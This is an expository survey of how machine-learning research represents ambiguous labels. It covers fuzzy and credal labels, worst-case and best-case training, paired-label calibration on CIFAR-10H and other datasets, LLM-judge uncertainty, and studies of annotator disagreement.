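A plain set of candidates cannot show that some are more plausible than others. A *fuzzy label* can, because it gives each class a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. The most plausible class gets 1, and the degrees have no fixed sum. Campagner (2023), in *Learning from Fuzzy Labels*, describes a way to compute them by dividing each class's votes by those of the winner. If seven people answer "cat" and three answer "dog", cat gets a degree of 1, dog gets 3/7, or about 0.43, and every other class gets 0.

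The degrees can serve as upper limits on probabilities, which turns the fuzzy label into a credal label, a set of probability distributions. In this example, dog can have a probability of at most 0.43, so cat can have any probability from 0.57 to 1, including its vote share of 0.7.

*Belief functions* are more general, since they attach weights to sets of classes. Couso and Dubois explain them with the example of an unreliable witness, an idea that the statistician Glenn Shafer built into a theory of evidence. Suppose a witness reports "cat or dog", and the listener thinks the report has an 80% chance of being reliable and a 20% chance of being worthless. The listener puts a weight of 0.8 on the set {cat, dog} and 0.2 on the set of all classes. The *belief* in an answer is the total weight on sets that lie entirely within it, and its *plausibility* is the total weight on sets that overlap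 with it.

| Answer | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 |
| Frog | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cat or dog | 0.8 | 1 |

No single distribution can reproduce this table. If "cat or dog" has probability 0.8, at least one animal must have probability 0.4 or more, but the listener has no evidence that favours either.

A richer notation can still omit some of the evidence. Campagner's rule uses only the ratio of the votes, so a fuzzy label, like a soft label, does not show how many people voted.

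### Best-case and worst-case learning

Superset learning and label relaxation both score a prediction against the most favourable member of the set. Other rules could use the least favourable member or an average. For example, with the fuzzy label from the 7-to-3 vote and a prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for cat, dog and frog, the loss is 0.511 if the animal is a cat and 1.204 if it is a dog. Campagner's general formula applies the chosen rule at each level of possibility. At levels up to 3/7, both animals are candidates, and above that only the cat is. The total loss is 0.51 under the best-case rule, 0.66 under the average and 0.81 under the worst-case rule.

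Best-case learning assumes that the right candidate is the one that fits the model most easily. This is reasonable when the wrong candidates vary from image to image and the right one is always present, but it fails when a wrong class always accompanies the right one. Campagner points out that no method limited to such labels could then detect an error. With fuzzy labels, best-case learning will also learn an annotator's mistake if the annotator always ranks the right class second, because it favours the annotator's first choice.

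Worst-case learning assumes only that the true label is somewhere in the set, and trains the network to minimise the largest loss that any label in the set could produce. With the label "cat or dog", the largest loss comes from whichever animal the network gives the lower probability, so the safest prediction is 0.5 for each. Advocates of sets reject this same even split as a training target. Here it is a precaution rather than a claim about how many of the animals are cats, but a user who sees only the output cannot tell which of these it represents.

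### Wang and Chau's two-headed classifier

Training on only the best case can produce unfounded confidence, while training on only the worst case can produce a 50% prediction that looks like a coin toss. Wang and Chau's *pessimistic-optimistic credal classifier*, published in September 2026, trains on both and reports the difference between them.

Wang and Chau start with a soft label, which may come from votes or from another model. They keep the probability of its most probable class as a lower limit and drop the other probabilities. For example, a soft label of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog becomes the credal label "at least 0.7 cat", and the remaining 0.3 can go to any class.

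The network has a shared body, which extracts features from the image, and two output layers, called heads, which each produce a distribution. Training lowers the worst-case loss of the pessimistic head and the best-case loss of the optimistic head. Cross-entropy changes linearly as probability moves from one class to another in the target, so these extremes occur when all of the free 0.3 goes to a single class. This avoids a potentially slow search through the infinitely many distributions in the set. The pessimistic target gives the 0.3 to the class to which the pessimistic head assigns the lowest probability, while the optimistic target gives it to the class to which the optimistic head assigns the highest.

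Suppose both heads currently predict 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for frog:

| Head | Class that gets the free 0.3 | Target (cat, dog, frog) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Frog | (0.7, 0, 0.3) | 0.7 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 1.05 |
| Optimistic | Cat | (1, 0, 0) | 0.51 |

The original soft label would have given a loss of 0.72, between the two. The code recomputes the targets at every step. The pessimistic head first raises its probability for frog. When frog overtakes dog, the free 0.3 moves to dog, and the two probabilities gradually even out. If the network can fit this label perfectly, the pessimistic head ends at (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) and the optimistic head at (1, 0, 0).

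The classifier's prediction is the set of all mixtures of the two outputs, which form a line segment between them:

(1 − λ) × pessimistic output + λ × optimistic output, for every λ from 0 to 1

Wang and Chau use the segment's midpoint when they need a single distribution. Their uncertainty score is the segment's length, measured as the *total variation distance* between its ends (half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities). In the example, the midpoint is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) and the score is ½ × (0.3 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.3. Unlike a deep ensemble, the method needs only one training run, and in Wang and Chau's experiments it usually offered the best balance of accuracy, calibration and selective classification.

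The example also shows some limits of the construction. The score of 0.3 is one minus the leading class's vote share, so an ordinary network trained on the soft label could also have produced it. The midpoint gives cat a probability of 0.85, which is higher than its vote share of 0.7. A line segment cannot cover the whole credal label, which for three classes is a triangle. The original soft label of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog lies in the triangle but not on the segment.

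A more serious problem is that the score depends on how the dataset stores its votes. Suppose the network cannot tell a thousand images apart, and 70% of annotators see a cat in each of them. If the dataset stores vote shares close to 0.7 for each image, the heads separate and the score is about 0.3. If it stores one annotator's answer per image instead, every label gives its class a probability of 1, and the credal label shrinks to a single distribution. Both heads then have the same targets and converge on (0.7, 0.3), so the score is zero. One vote per image is weaker evidence than ten, but it leads to a lower uncertainty score because the spread measures imprecision within each label and is unaffected by conflict between labels.

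### Sets spanned by several labellers

If a dataset records who gave each label, a different kind of credal set is possible. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, March 2026) treats each labeller as giving one complete account of how inputs receive labels, expressed as a joint distribution over inputs and labels. Its credal set contains these distributions and all mixtures of them, whereas a credal label applies to a single image.

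The width of such a set, which they call its diameter, is the largest total variation distance between any two members, and the two most distant members are individual labellers. If everyone labels the same kind of images, the distance between two labellers is the distance between their answers, averaged over images. If both labellers are consistent, meaning they always give the same image the same label, their distance on each image is 0 if they agree and 1 if they do not. For consistent labellers, the diameter is therefore the largest disagreement rate between any pair. If Ana and Ben disagree on 5% of images, Ben and Chloe on 10%, and Ana and Chloe on 12%, the diameter is 0.12.

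This partly answers the complaint that sets are arbitrary, because a set's diameter can be measured instead of chosen, even without knowing any correct answers. Venkatesh and colleagues calculate that with ten labellers, about 375 images are enough to estimate the diameter to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

If labellers are inconsistent, their disagreement rate gives only an upper limit on the distance between their label distributions. Suppose two people each independently answer "cat" to a blurred image 70% of the time. They will disagree 42% of the time, even though their distributions are identical.

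The measured diameter also applies only to the images used to measure it. Suppose two labellers agree on all sharp photographs but disagree on half of the blurred ones. If 2% of the training photographs are blurred, they disagree on 1% of the training set. If the classifier is then used on a security camera whose pictures are 60% blurred, the same two people would disagree on 30% of them. Venkatesh and colleagues call this a *gating effect*, because the mix of inputs determines how much of the disagreement shows up. They demonstrated it with two simulated labellers who put the boundary between two classes at different points on a line. They took two input distributions a fixed distance apart and moved the pair along the line. The distance between the resulting joint distributions of inputs and labels rose sharply when the inputs fell between the two boundaries. A modest change in inputs can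 therefore reveal disagreement that did not show up in the training data.

For training, Venkatesh and colleagues recommend lowering the loss for whichever labeller the model currently fits worst. This is worst-case learning in which the cases are the individual labellers. They argue that it would protect rare findings in medical images that only some radiologists notice and that a majority vote would erase. The same rule also gives a bad labeller a great deal of influence. Someone who clicks at random among ten classes is at a distance of 0.9 from any consistent labeller, so including them widens the set. If all the labellers share a mistake, the set's diameter is zero and the truth lies outside it. Their experiments used only simulated labellers, so they do not show how often either problem arises in practice.

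### How wide a set should be

A set of distributions can be too wide to settle a decision. The photo service in the earlier example pays 2 units to have an image checked and loses 10 if it files the image wrongly. If it knows only that the probability of "cat" is at least 0.7, filing the image under "cat" has an expected cost between 0 and 3. The cost of checking falls within that range, so the service needs a further rule, such as choosing the option with the lowest worst-case expected cost. Someone who insists on a single distribution can fairly object that such a rule brings back the kind of assumption the set was meant to avoid.

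Narrowing the set of distributions makes decisions easier but increases the risk of excluding the true distribution. The set of all distributions always contains the true one but is useless, while a single distribution is as precise as possible but almost certainly wrong to some degree. Wang and Chau's guarantee for their averaged prediction assumes *coverage*, meaning that the set contains the true distribution, and weakens as the labels get wider.

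Their way of building labels from votes does not ensure coverage, as they acknowledge. Suppose 70% of all annotators would label an image "cat", and the dataset maker asks ten of them. Eight or more will answer "cat" about 38% of the time, and the credal label will be "at least 0.8 cat" or narrower, which excludes the true distribution. Subtracting 0.2 from the vote share before using it as the lower limit reduces the failure rate to about 3%, because only a unanimous vote then sets the limit too high. It also raises the label's average width from 0.3 to 0.5. With a thousand annotators, a margin of about 0.03 would keep the failure rate similarly low. A margin that depends on the number of votes would also make the label's width reflect how many people voted.

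One can also widen only the labels that look suspicious. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (Lienen and Hüllermeier, 2023) keeps every recorded class as a candidate and adds any other class whose predicted probability passes a threshold. The threshold is lowered during training, as the network's predictions become more trustworthy. On CIFAR-10 with 50% random label noise, the candidate sets for mislabelled images grew and then shrank, while the share of these sets that included the true class rose almost steadily. The sets for correctly labelled images hardly changed. Test accuracy reached 86.5%, against 55.0% for ordinary cross-entropy training and about 60% for label relaxation, which widens every label equally.

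Lienen and Hüllermeier could measure coverage of the true class because they had corrupted the labels themselves. With naturally ambiguous labels, the true distribution is unknown, so nobody can check coverage directly. The method also relies on the network to identify good candidate classes. With 75% noise, average accuracy fell to 48% and varied widely between runs, presumably because networks that had learned from mostly wrong labels often added the wrong classes.

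## The view that ambiguity must be measured with repeated labels

If an image's true label distribution is unknown, nobody can check whether a credal label contains it. Asking several people about the same image gives direct evidence about that distribution. Some researchers therefore change the data rather than the training target. They collect two or more independent labels per input, record which labels belong to the same input, and use them to learn a distribution over label distributions. Peterson and colleagues also had repeated labels, but they averaged the votes on each image into a single soft label.

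### Two opinions per scan

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain the idea with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance for every scan in a large group. Each of these scans might divide doctors evenly, in which case the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. Or half the scans might clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it is not, but the model has not learned to tell them apart. In that case the uncertainty is entirely epistemic.

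One doctor's opinion per scan can't show which it is. If 1 means "cast" and 0 means "no cast", half the labels are 1 and a prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated in both cases. Labelling more scans this way only makes the estimate of that 50% more precise.

A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan shows whether the scans are toss-ups or clear-cut. On toss-ups, the two doctors agree only half the time, so the label pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally common. On clear-cut scans they always agree, so only 00 and 11 occur. Ten agreeing pairs in a row would already be strong evidence that the scans are clear-cut, since toss-ups produce such a run about once in a thousand tries.

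The *pair covariance* measures the difference. It is the share of pairs in which both labels are 1, minus the square of the overall share of 1s. The middle row of the table shows another group, in which half the scans have a 90% chance of being labelled "cast" and half have a 10% chance.

| Scans in the group | Share of 1s | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Pair covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All toss-ups | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
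| Half at 90%, half at 10% | 50% | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% | 0.16 |
| Half clearly yes, half clearly no | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |

If a scan has probability p of the label "cast", two independent doctors both give that label with probability p². The covariance is therefore the average of p² minus the square of the average p, which is the variance of p across the scans that the model lumps together. The rest of the 0.25 is the aleatoric part, the average of p(1 − p), which equals half the rate at which the doctors disagree. In the middle row they disagree on 18% of scans, so the aleatoric part is 0.09, and adding the covariance of 0.16 gives 0.25.

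The epistemic part depends on the model as much as on the scans. If a better model learned to separate the clear-cut scans into two groups, the covariance within each group would be zero.

### Predicting pairs

A real network has to output the variance as part of its prediction. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a network on inputs that each have two independent labels, and have it predict the pair. With ten classes, it outputs a table of 100 probabilities, one for each combination of labels. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on the pairs.

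The title comes from a comparison with a student who peeks at a neighbour's answer. Peeking helps only a student who didn't already know how experts answer the question. In the same way, seeing one label should change a network's prediction of the other only if the network has not pinned down p(y|x). The estimated variance for a label y is

variance = p(y) × (p(second label is y, given that the first is y) − p(y))

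On toss-up scans, after one doctor votes for a cast, the probability that a second vote is also for a cast stays at 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. On clear-cut scans, that probability rises to 1 and the variance is 0.25. In the mixed group, it rises to 0.82 and the variance is 0.16.

Johnson and colleagues call a model *second-order calibrated* if, for every group of inputs it doesn't distinguish, its predicted probabilities equal the average of p(y|x) over the group and its predicted covariances equal the actual covariances of p(y|x). They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of labels for the same input, so anyone with paired labels can check it by counting, even though nobody observes p(y|x). If the model gives the pair "cast, cast" a probability of 41%, that pair should turn up 41% of the time.

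The variance also limits how often predictions can be far from the true probabilities. If a calibrated model gives a group of inputs a variance V, then at most a share β of them have a true probability more than √(V/β) away from the prediction. With a prediction of 50%, V = 0.002 and β = 5%, the distance is 0.2, so at least 95% of these inputs have a true probability between 0.3 and 0.7. For two classes, Johnson and colleagues also show how to use held-out pairs to widen the interval so that it remains valid when the model is badly calibrated.

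The method extends to text, where a question can have many correct answers. In one test, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π, such as that a digit is even or that its name has three letters. Johnson and colleagues measured the model's confidence in a statement by dividing the probability it gave the statement by the probability it gave the same statement after being given it as a first answer. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, the ratio was 0.25 for a statement that the digit is six and 0.53 for a statement that it is even. In a calibrated model, one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on the share of false statements. The limit usually held, but some ratios were above 1, which is impossible in a calibrated model, and a few malformed answers had ratios of around 10,000.

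### One label entered twice

Most datasets have only one label per input, and entering that label twice does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a calibrated pair model trained on such copies has a covariance equal to the total uncertainty, the sum of the two. In the X-ray example, copying turns every label into 00 or 11, so a group of toss-up scans gets a covariance of 0.25, the same as a group of clear-cut scans.

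They confirmed this on synthetic data whose noise was strongest near the middle of the input range. When a network was trained on copied values, its covariance peaked there, as if it lacked knowledge of that region. With two independent values per input, the peak disappeared and the covariance was large only outside the training range.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, uses single labels to define a similar-sounding property, *epistemic calibration*. It requires that whenever a model outputs a particular distribution over probabilities, the labels match that distribution's mean on average. A model could satisfy this on the X-rays by rating every scan a toss-up or by rating every scan clear-cut, since both outputs have a mean of 50%. Hoarau proves that, for a model with this property, the spread of the output gives no information about the label beyond what the mean gives. Testing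 for the property can reveal a model whose mean is wrong at some levels of spread, but it cannot distinguish toss-ups from clear-cut scans.

### More than two labels

Two groups of inputs can have the same variance and still differ in other ways, so Ahdritz and colleagues generalise from pairs of labels to *k-snapshots*, which are k labels drawn independently for the same input. They want the model to output a whole mixture, which is a weighted collection of label distributions. A model is *higher-order calibrated* if the mixture it gives an input matches the actual mixture of p(y|x) among all inputs that receive that output.

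Their simplest method takes an ordinary trained classifier and groups held-out inputs that receive similar predictions, for example all scans with a predicted probability between 0.60 and 0.65. Several doctors then label each scan in the group. The new prediction for every scan in the group is the collection of vote shares, such as 5 out of 5 for one scan and 2 out of 5 for another. Only the held-out inputs need repeated labels, so the large training set can keep one label per input.

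Higher-order calibration gives the standard decomposition of uncertainty a definite meaning. The average entropy of the distributions in the mixture equals the true average entropy of p(y|x) in the group, and the mutual information measures how much p(y|x) varies within the group. Higher-order calibration can also be used to test the coverage of a credal set. If a set of distributions holds 90% of the mixture's weight, it contains p(y|x) for 90% of the inputs in the group. Neither guarantee applies to an individual scan, because the model does not distinguish between the scans in a group.

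With finite k, the vote shares are only a coarse picture of p(y|x). Ahdritz and colleagues prove that perfect calibration on k-snapshots brings a model within a distance of

number of classes / (2√k)

of higher-order calibration, on a scale from 0 to 2. For two classes the limit is 0.71 with two labels per input, 0.32 with ten and 0.10 with a hundred, so halving it takes four times as many labels. For ten classes it does not rule anything out until k reaches 7.

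Whether two labels per example are enough depends on the quantity being measured. *Brier entropy*, 4p(1 − p) for two classes, measures spread on a scale from 0 for a certain label to 1 for a toss-up. Its average over a group depends only on the averages of p and p², which can both be estimated from pairs of labels. This average is twice the rate at which two annotators disagree.

The usual entropy, based on logarithms, is harder to estimate from repeated labels. Suppose half the scans in one group have a 25% chance of the label "cast" and half have a 75% chance. In another group, three quarters of the scans have a 50% chance, one eighth are always labelled "cast" and one eighth never are. Both groups have a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.0625 and an average Brier entropy of 0.75, but their average logarithmic entropies are 0.562 and 0.520. Two labels per scan cannot separate the groups, and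 neither can three. With four labels, all four agree on 32% of scans in the first group and 34% in the second, a difference that takes thousands of scans to establish. For this reason, Ahdritz and colleagues recommend Brier entropy for most practical purposes.

The number of snapshots that guarantees an accurate mixture also rises with the number of classes, because it grows in proportion to the number of possible label combinations. With ten classes, there are 55 possible combinations of two labels, 2,002 of five and 92,378 of ten. Even with two classes and two labels per example, the guarantee requires about 74,000 pairs from a group to estimate that group's average Brier entropy to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. This is far more than the task needs, because the proof relies on estimating the whole mixture. Counting how often the two labels disagree takes only about 400 pairs, by the usual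 formula for an opinion poll.

Checking a finished model is also practical. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a model's second-order calibration error from n pairs. The estimate's own error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and the paper proves that no method can do much better in this setting. The method first adds a little random noise to the model's outputs, so that evidence from inputs with similar outputs can be combined. Without this kind of smoothing or grouping, the estimate might never become accurate, however many pairs one collects. The same calculation also gives a correction for both the predicted probability and its variance.

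### Tests on CIFAR-10H

CIFAR-10H has about 50 votes per image, so researchers can treat the vote shares as p(y|x) and compare estimates with them. Johnson and colleagues trained networks on half of the images, using two randomly chosen votes for each, and tested them on the other half. They compared each network's estimated variance with the actual squared error of its probabilities. In a harder version of the task, they scrambled the central pixels of each image and added classes that made the labels more variable. SNGP, in the last row, is a network designed to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs.

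| Method | Estimated variance | Actual squared error | Second-order calibration error | Estimated variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task | Second-order calibration error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.011 |

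The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but the disagreement among its members did not change. The pair predictors' variance rose with their error. Every method received the same two votes per image, but the ensemble treated them as separate examples, so the improvement came from the information about which votes belonged to the same image. The pair predictors lost little accuracy, scoring 93.6% and 94.9% against the original labels, compared with 94.9% for the ensemble.

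Ahdritz and colleagues trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and used half of CIFAR-10H to adjust its predictions with k-snapshots. They sorted images into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence. They then measured the gap between the estimated and actual average entropy of the votes in each group.

| Method | Error in aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.308 |
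| 1 label per image | 0.501 |
| 2 labels per image | 0.307 |
| 5 labels per image | 0.158 |
| 10 labels per image | 0.088 |
| 50 labels per image | 0.026 |

Two labels per image were no better than an ensemble here, though they were clearly better in the other experiment, because the two experiments measured different things. Pairs of labels determine a variance exactly but estimate entropy poorly. When two classes are equally likely, two votes agree half the time and give an entropy of zero, so the average entropy of the vote shares is 0.347 when the true value is 0.693. Five or ten votes reduce this error. The score for 50 labels is somewhat better than it should be, because the votes used as the truth also numbered only about 50 per image.

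On FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces with ten emotion labels each, the same method's error fell from 0.349 with two labels to 0.139 with four and 0.041 with ten. Training a network to predict the snapshots directly worked less well, with an error of 0.355 at four labels.

The separation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty seems to reflect real differences between images. For the adjusted CIFAR-10 model, the images with the most epistemic uncertainty relative to aleatoric were mainly close crops and unusual angles, which people still recognised easily. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures that annotators had disagreed about.

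### A judge and a pool of experts

Companies increasingly use large language models as judges to grade the output of other AI systems in place of human experts. Experts can then check only some of the items, and someone has to decide which. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* proposes a model with three levels: the individual annotators, the pool they form, and a belief about the pool's distribution over labels.

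The belief starts from the judge's prediction, which counts as a number of imaginary labels. This number is called *trust*. Suppose the judge predicts that 70% of experts would accept an answer, and its trust is 5. The belief starts with 3.5 imaginary labels for "acceptable" and 1.5 for "unacceptable". If two experts then label the answer acceptable and three label it unacceptable, the totals become 5.5 and 4.5, and the estimated share of experts who would accept it drops to 55%.

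| | Estimated share "acceptable" | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's prediction alone | 70% | 0.611 | 0.523 | 0.088 |
| After five expert labels | 55% | 0.688 | 0.641 | 0.047 |

The five labels nearly halved the epistemic uncertainty, but total uncertainty rose because the experts disagreed more than the judge had predicted. A company that sent the items with the highest total uncertainty to experts would now be more likely to pick this item again, although another label would be less informative than before.

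The trust comes from a regression on labels that experts have already given, and this step also needs repeated labels. If an item has only one label, the model gives that label the judge's predicted probability whatever the trust is, so the item carries no information about trust. Items with two labels do carry some. For example, suppose the judge always predicts 50%. If pairs of experts always agree, the fitted trust is zero, and if they agree only half the time, as on the toss-up scans, it is unlimited.

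In a test with known answers, a language model predicted the rolls of 500 biased three-sided dice from descriptions of varying detail. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error of the combined estimate and 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls. For the aleatoric estimate, the same two correlations were −0.12 and 0.45. The model's stated confidence was much less informative. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when the only information was that the die was weighted, though the model's predictions were about equally wrong in both cases.

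The second test used ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 people's judgments on whether one sentence follows from the other. Getting one more label for the 10% of items with the highest epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when items were chosen by total uncertainty and 8.3 when they were chosen at random. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, and the difference between 14.3 and 15.0 is well within the noise. The fitted trust was nearly the same for every item, about five labels, so the ranking by epistemic uncertainty mostly reflected how many labels each item already had. The result supports recording the number of labels, which a plain soft label omits, more than it supports the rest of the model.

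### Outcomes that happen only once

A patient either recovers without a cast or doesn't, and nobody can repeat the recovery to get a second label. Ahdritz and colleagues accept that their method cannot be applied to such outcomes, but they attribute this limit to the task. They argue that if a model cannot tell the scans in a group apart, single outcomes look the same whether each scan leaves recovery uncertain or settles it, so no other method could distinguish the two cases from those outcomes without further assumptions.

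Foglia and colleagues add that repeated measurements are already normal in experimental science. They used wind-tunnel data recorded 1,000 times per second for ten seconds at each combination of airspeed and wing angle, and drew two sets of 250 readings from each combination. The average covariance was more than twelve times as high at an airspeed missing from the training data as at the airspeeds in it, though it varied widely between runs.

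When an outcome cannot be repeated, researchers can still ask several doctors for their opinions. The model then learns how many doctors would recommend a cast rather than how likely a patient is to recover. Even among scans on which all the doctors agree, some patients' recovery may have been a matter of chance.

### Annotators who are not independent

The arithmetic of pairs works only if the two labels are independent for a given scan. Suppose the second doctor can see the first doctor's answer, copies it 40% of the time and otherwise decides independently. On toss-up scans, the pair 11 then makes up 35% of pairs instead of 25%, and the covariance is 0.10 instead of zero. This makes the model appear to be missing something about the scans, although the covariance comes entirely from the copying.

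Asking the same doctor twice can cause a larger error. Suppose half of all doctors always recommend a cast for a certain kind of fracture and half never do. Two randomly chosen doctors give all four pairs of answers equally often, which correctly shows that doctors disagree. One doctor asked twice always gives the same answer, so the covariance is 0.25 and the scans look clear-cut. The remedy is to draw annotators at random for each input, hide their answers from one another and never use the same person for both labels in a pair.

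That remedy has its own limitation, because random pairs cannot distinguish disagreement between doctors from each doctor's own inconsistency. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* notes that this problem arises whenever each annotator labels each item only once. The paper counts both sources of variation as aleatoric and needs only their sum. Separating them requires asking some annotators the same question again and analysing those answers separately.

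### Errors that the whole pool shares

If every doctor in the pool overlooks a certain hairline fracture that needs a cast, every pair of labels for such scans is 00. The pair covariance is zero, the model predicts "no cast" with near certainty, and its estimated epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. A pair predictor would still pass every calibration test on labels from this pool. Similarly, if a wind tunnel's force balance reads 2% too high throughout a recording, any two readings from that recording share the error.

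Defenders can answer that the method correctly estimates its stated target, which in Ahdritz and colleagues' X-ray example is the probability of a cast "taken over all doctors' opinions". That is enough for a company that wants its judge to predict what its experts would say. It is not enough for a hospital that wants to know which patients need a cast, because a low variance means only that the model has learned the doctors' habits.

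Single labels, soft labels and sets of labels from the same doctors would miss the fracture too, so the objection is no reason to prefer them to repeated labels. It does show a limit to what more labels from one pool can achieve. Finding the error takes a different label source, such as CT scans for a random sample of the patients. If the scans show the fracture in 30 of 200 patients whom every doctor sent home without a cast, the hospital learns of missed fractures that more opinions from the same doctors could not have revealed.

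## The view that disagreement has no single right answer behind it

Whether a joke is offensive or a reply sarcastic depends partly on the reader, so no test can settle it in the way a CT scan can show that every doctor missed a fracture. Some researchers therefore argue that people often label an input differently because they read it differently or hold different values, and that treating those differences as error discards information.

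### The case for keeping disagreement

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses the term *human label variation* for differences between labels that are all plausible, and reserves "error" for slips such as lapses of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold. In one of Plank's examples, someone asks a friend whether everything is OK and hears "I'm just mad at my agent". One annotator may reasonably count this as a no, because the friend is angry, and another may just as reasonably count it as a yes, because nothing serious has happened.

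Most projects nevertheless test models against a single label per item, so a model that has learned that both readings are reasonable gets no credit for it. Plank asks dataset makers to release every annotator's labels, even if only for part of the data.

Differences between annotators are often systematic. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on annotator disagreement. In one, members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. In others, annotators' political and racial attitudes correlated with which posts they called toxic, including posts in African American English. If academics outnumber community members in a pool, the majority label will follow the academics' reading, and collecting more labels from the same pool won't change that. For other tasks, such as judging how similar two words are, demographic differences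 explain little of the disagreement.

A soft label preserves the minority's share of the vote but not how each person voted. Suppose half of readers call a joke offensive. If every reader has a settled opinion, knowing who will answer removes all uncertainty about the label, and the entropy drops from 0.693 nats to zero. Knowing who will answer doesn't help if each reader is equally likely to give either answer. The soft label is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases. Predicting individual readers' answers can therefore remove some of the uncertainty that looks aleatoric for the pool.

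### Predicting individual annotators

A model can use that information only if the training data records who gave each label. Xu and Jurgens describe two main designs. One gives each annotator a separate output layer on top of a shared network. The other represents each annotator as a list of learned numbers, which the network combines with the text. This second design works better when there are thousands of annotators who each label only a few items.

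*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring competition that compares such systems. Fifteen teams predicted the distribution of labels for each item, each annotator's own label, or both. The table shows the results for individual annotators' labels. For irony and inference, the error is based on how many labels were wrong. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which annotators rated on a scale, it is the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's rating, as a fraction of the scale.

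| Task | Annotators | Error, always guessing the most frequent label | Error, best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Inference between sentences | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |

Systems predicted individual annotators' labels well when the same four people had labelled everything, and much less well when hundreds of people had each labelled a small part of the data. Having more labels from each person was not the only advantage, because the best systems on the two small datasets also used explanations that the annotators had written. The three top-ranked systems overall predicted individual labels first and derived the label distributions from them, which suggests that modelling individual annotators also helps to predict how labels are distributed across the group.

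The overall winner gained a lot from seeing examples of an annotator's earlier labels and almost nothing from demographic details. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Beyond Demographics*, where they trained a language model on 147,297 labels from 2,614 people across five subjective tasks, including rating offensiveness and politeness. On new texts labelled by annotators from the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions somewhat, but adding each annotator's ID number improved them much more. The demographic details helped mainly when a person's combination of them was unique and so worked like an ID. For new annotators, neither kind of information helped.

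These models learned the labelling habits of particular people but little about groups. A developer who wants to predict a new person's labels will probably need some labels from that person. The competition did not test this, because every annotator in its test data also appeared in the training data.

### Separating mistakes from valid variation

Keeping every label preserves mistakes as well as genuine disagreement. To try to separate the two, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The annotators could choose several labels for a pair but had to explain each in a sentence, which produced 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations without names and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody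 who had given it stood by their own explanation.

In one pair, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, but in the second round all four annotators, including that one, rejected the explanation given for it. Another chose contradiction and later withdrew it, although two colleagues found it reasonable. The other two chose neutral because the first sentence gives no maximum price, and all four accepted this explanation.

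The agreement score in the next table is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

| Labels counted | Distinct labels on the 500 pairs | Labels per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those an author stood by | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those at least two of the other three accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

About 15% of the labels were errors by the annotators' own judgment, and the rate rises to 27% when their colleagues judge the labels instead. Removing the 15% still left an average of 1.5 labels per pair, so mistakes explain only some of the disagreement. The share of valid variation would be lower in ordinary data, because ChaosNLI was built from pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

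A label that few people choose can still be correct. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers had chosen them, and checked whether the errors came first. The ranking had an average precision of 32.5%, against 14.7% for a random order. Ranking the labels by how the three other annotators judged the explanations for them did better, at 46.5%.

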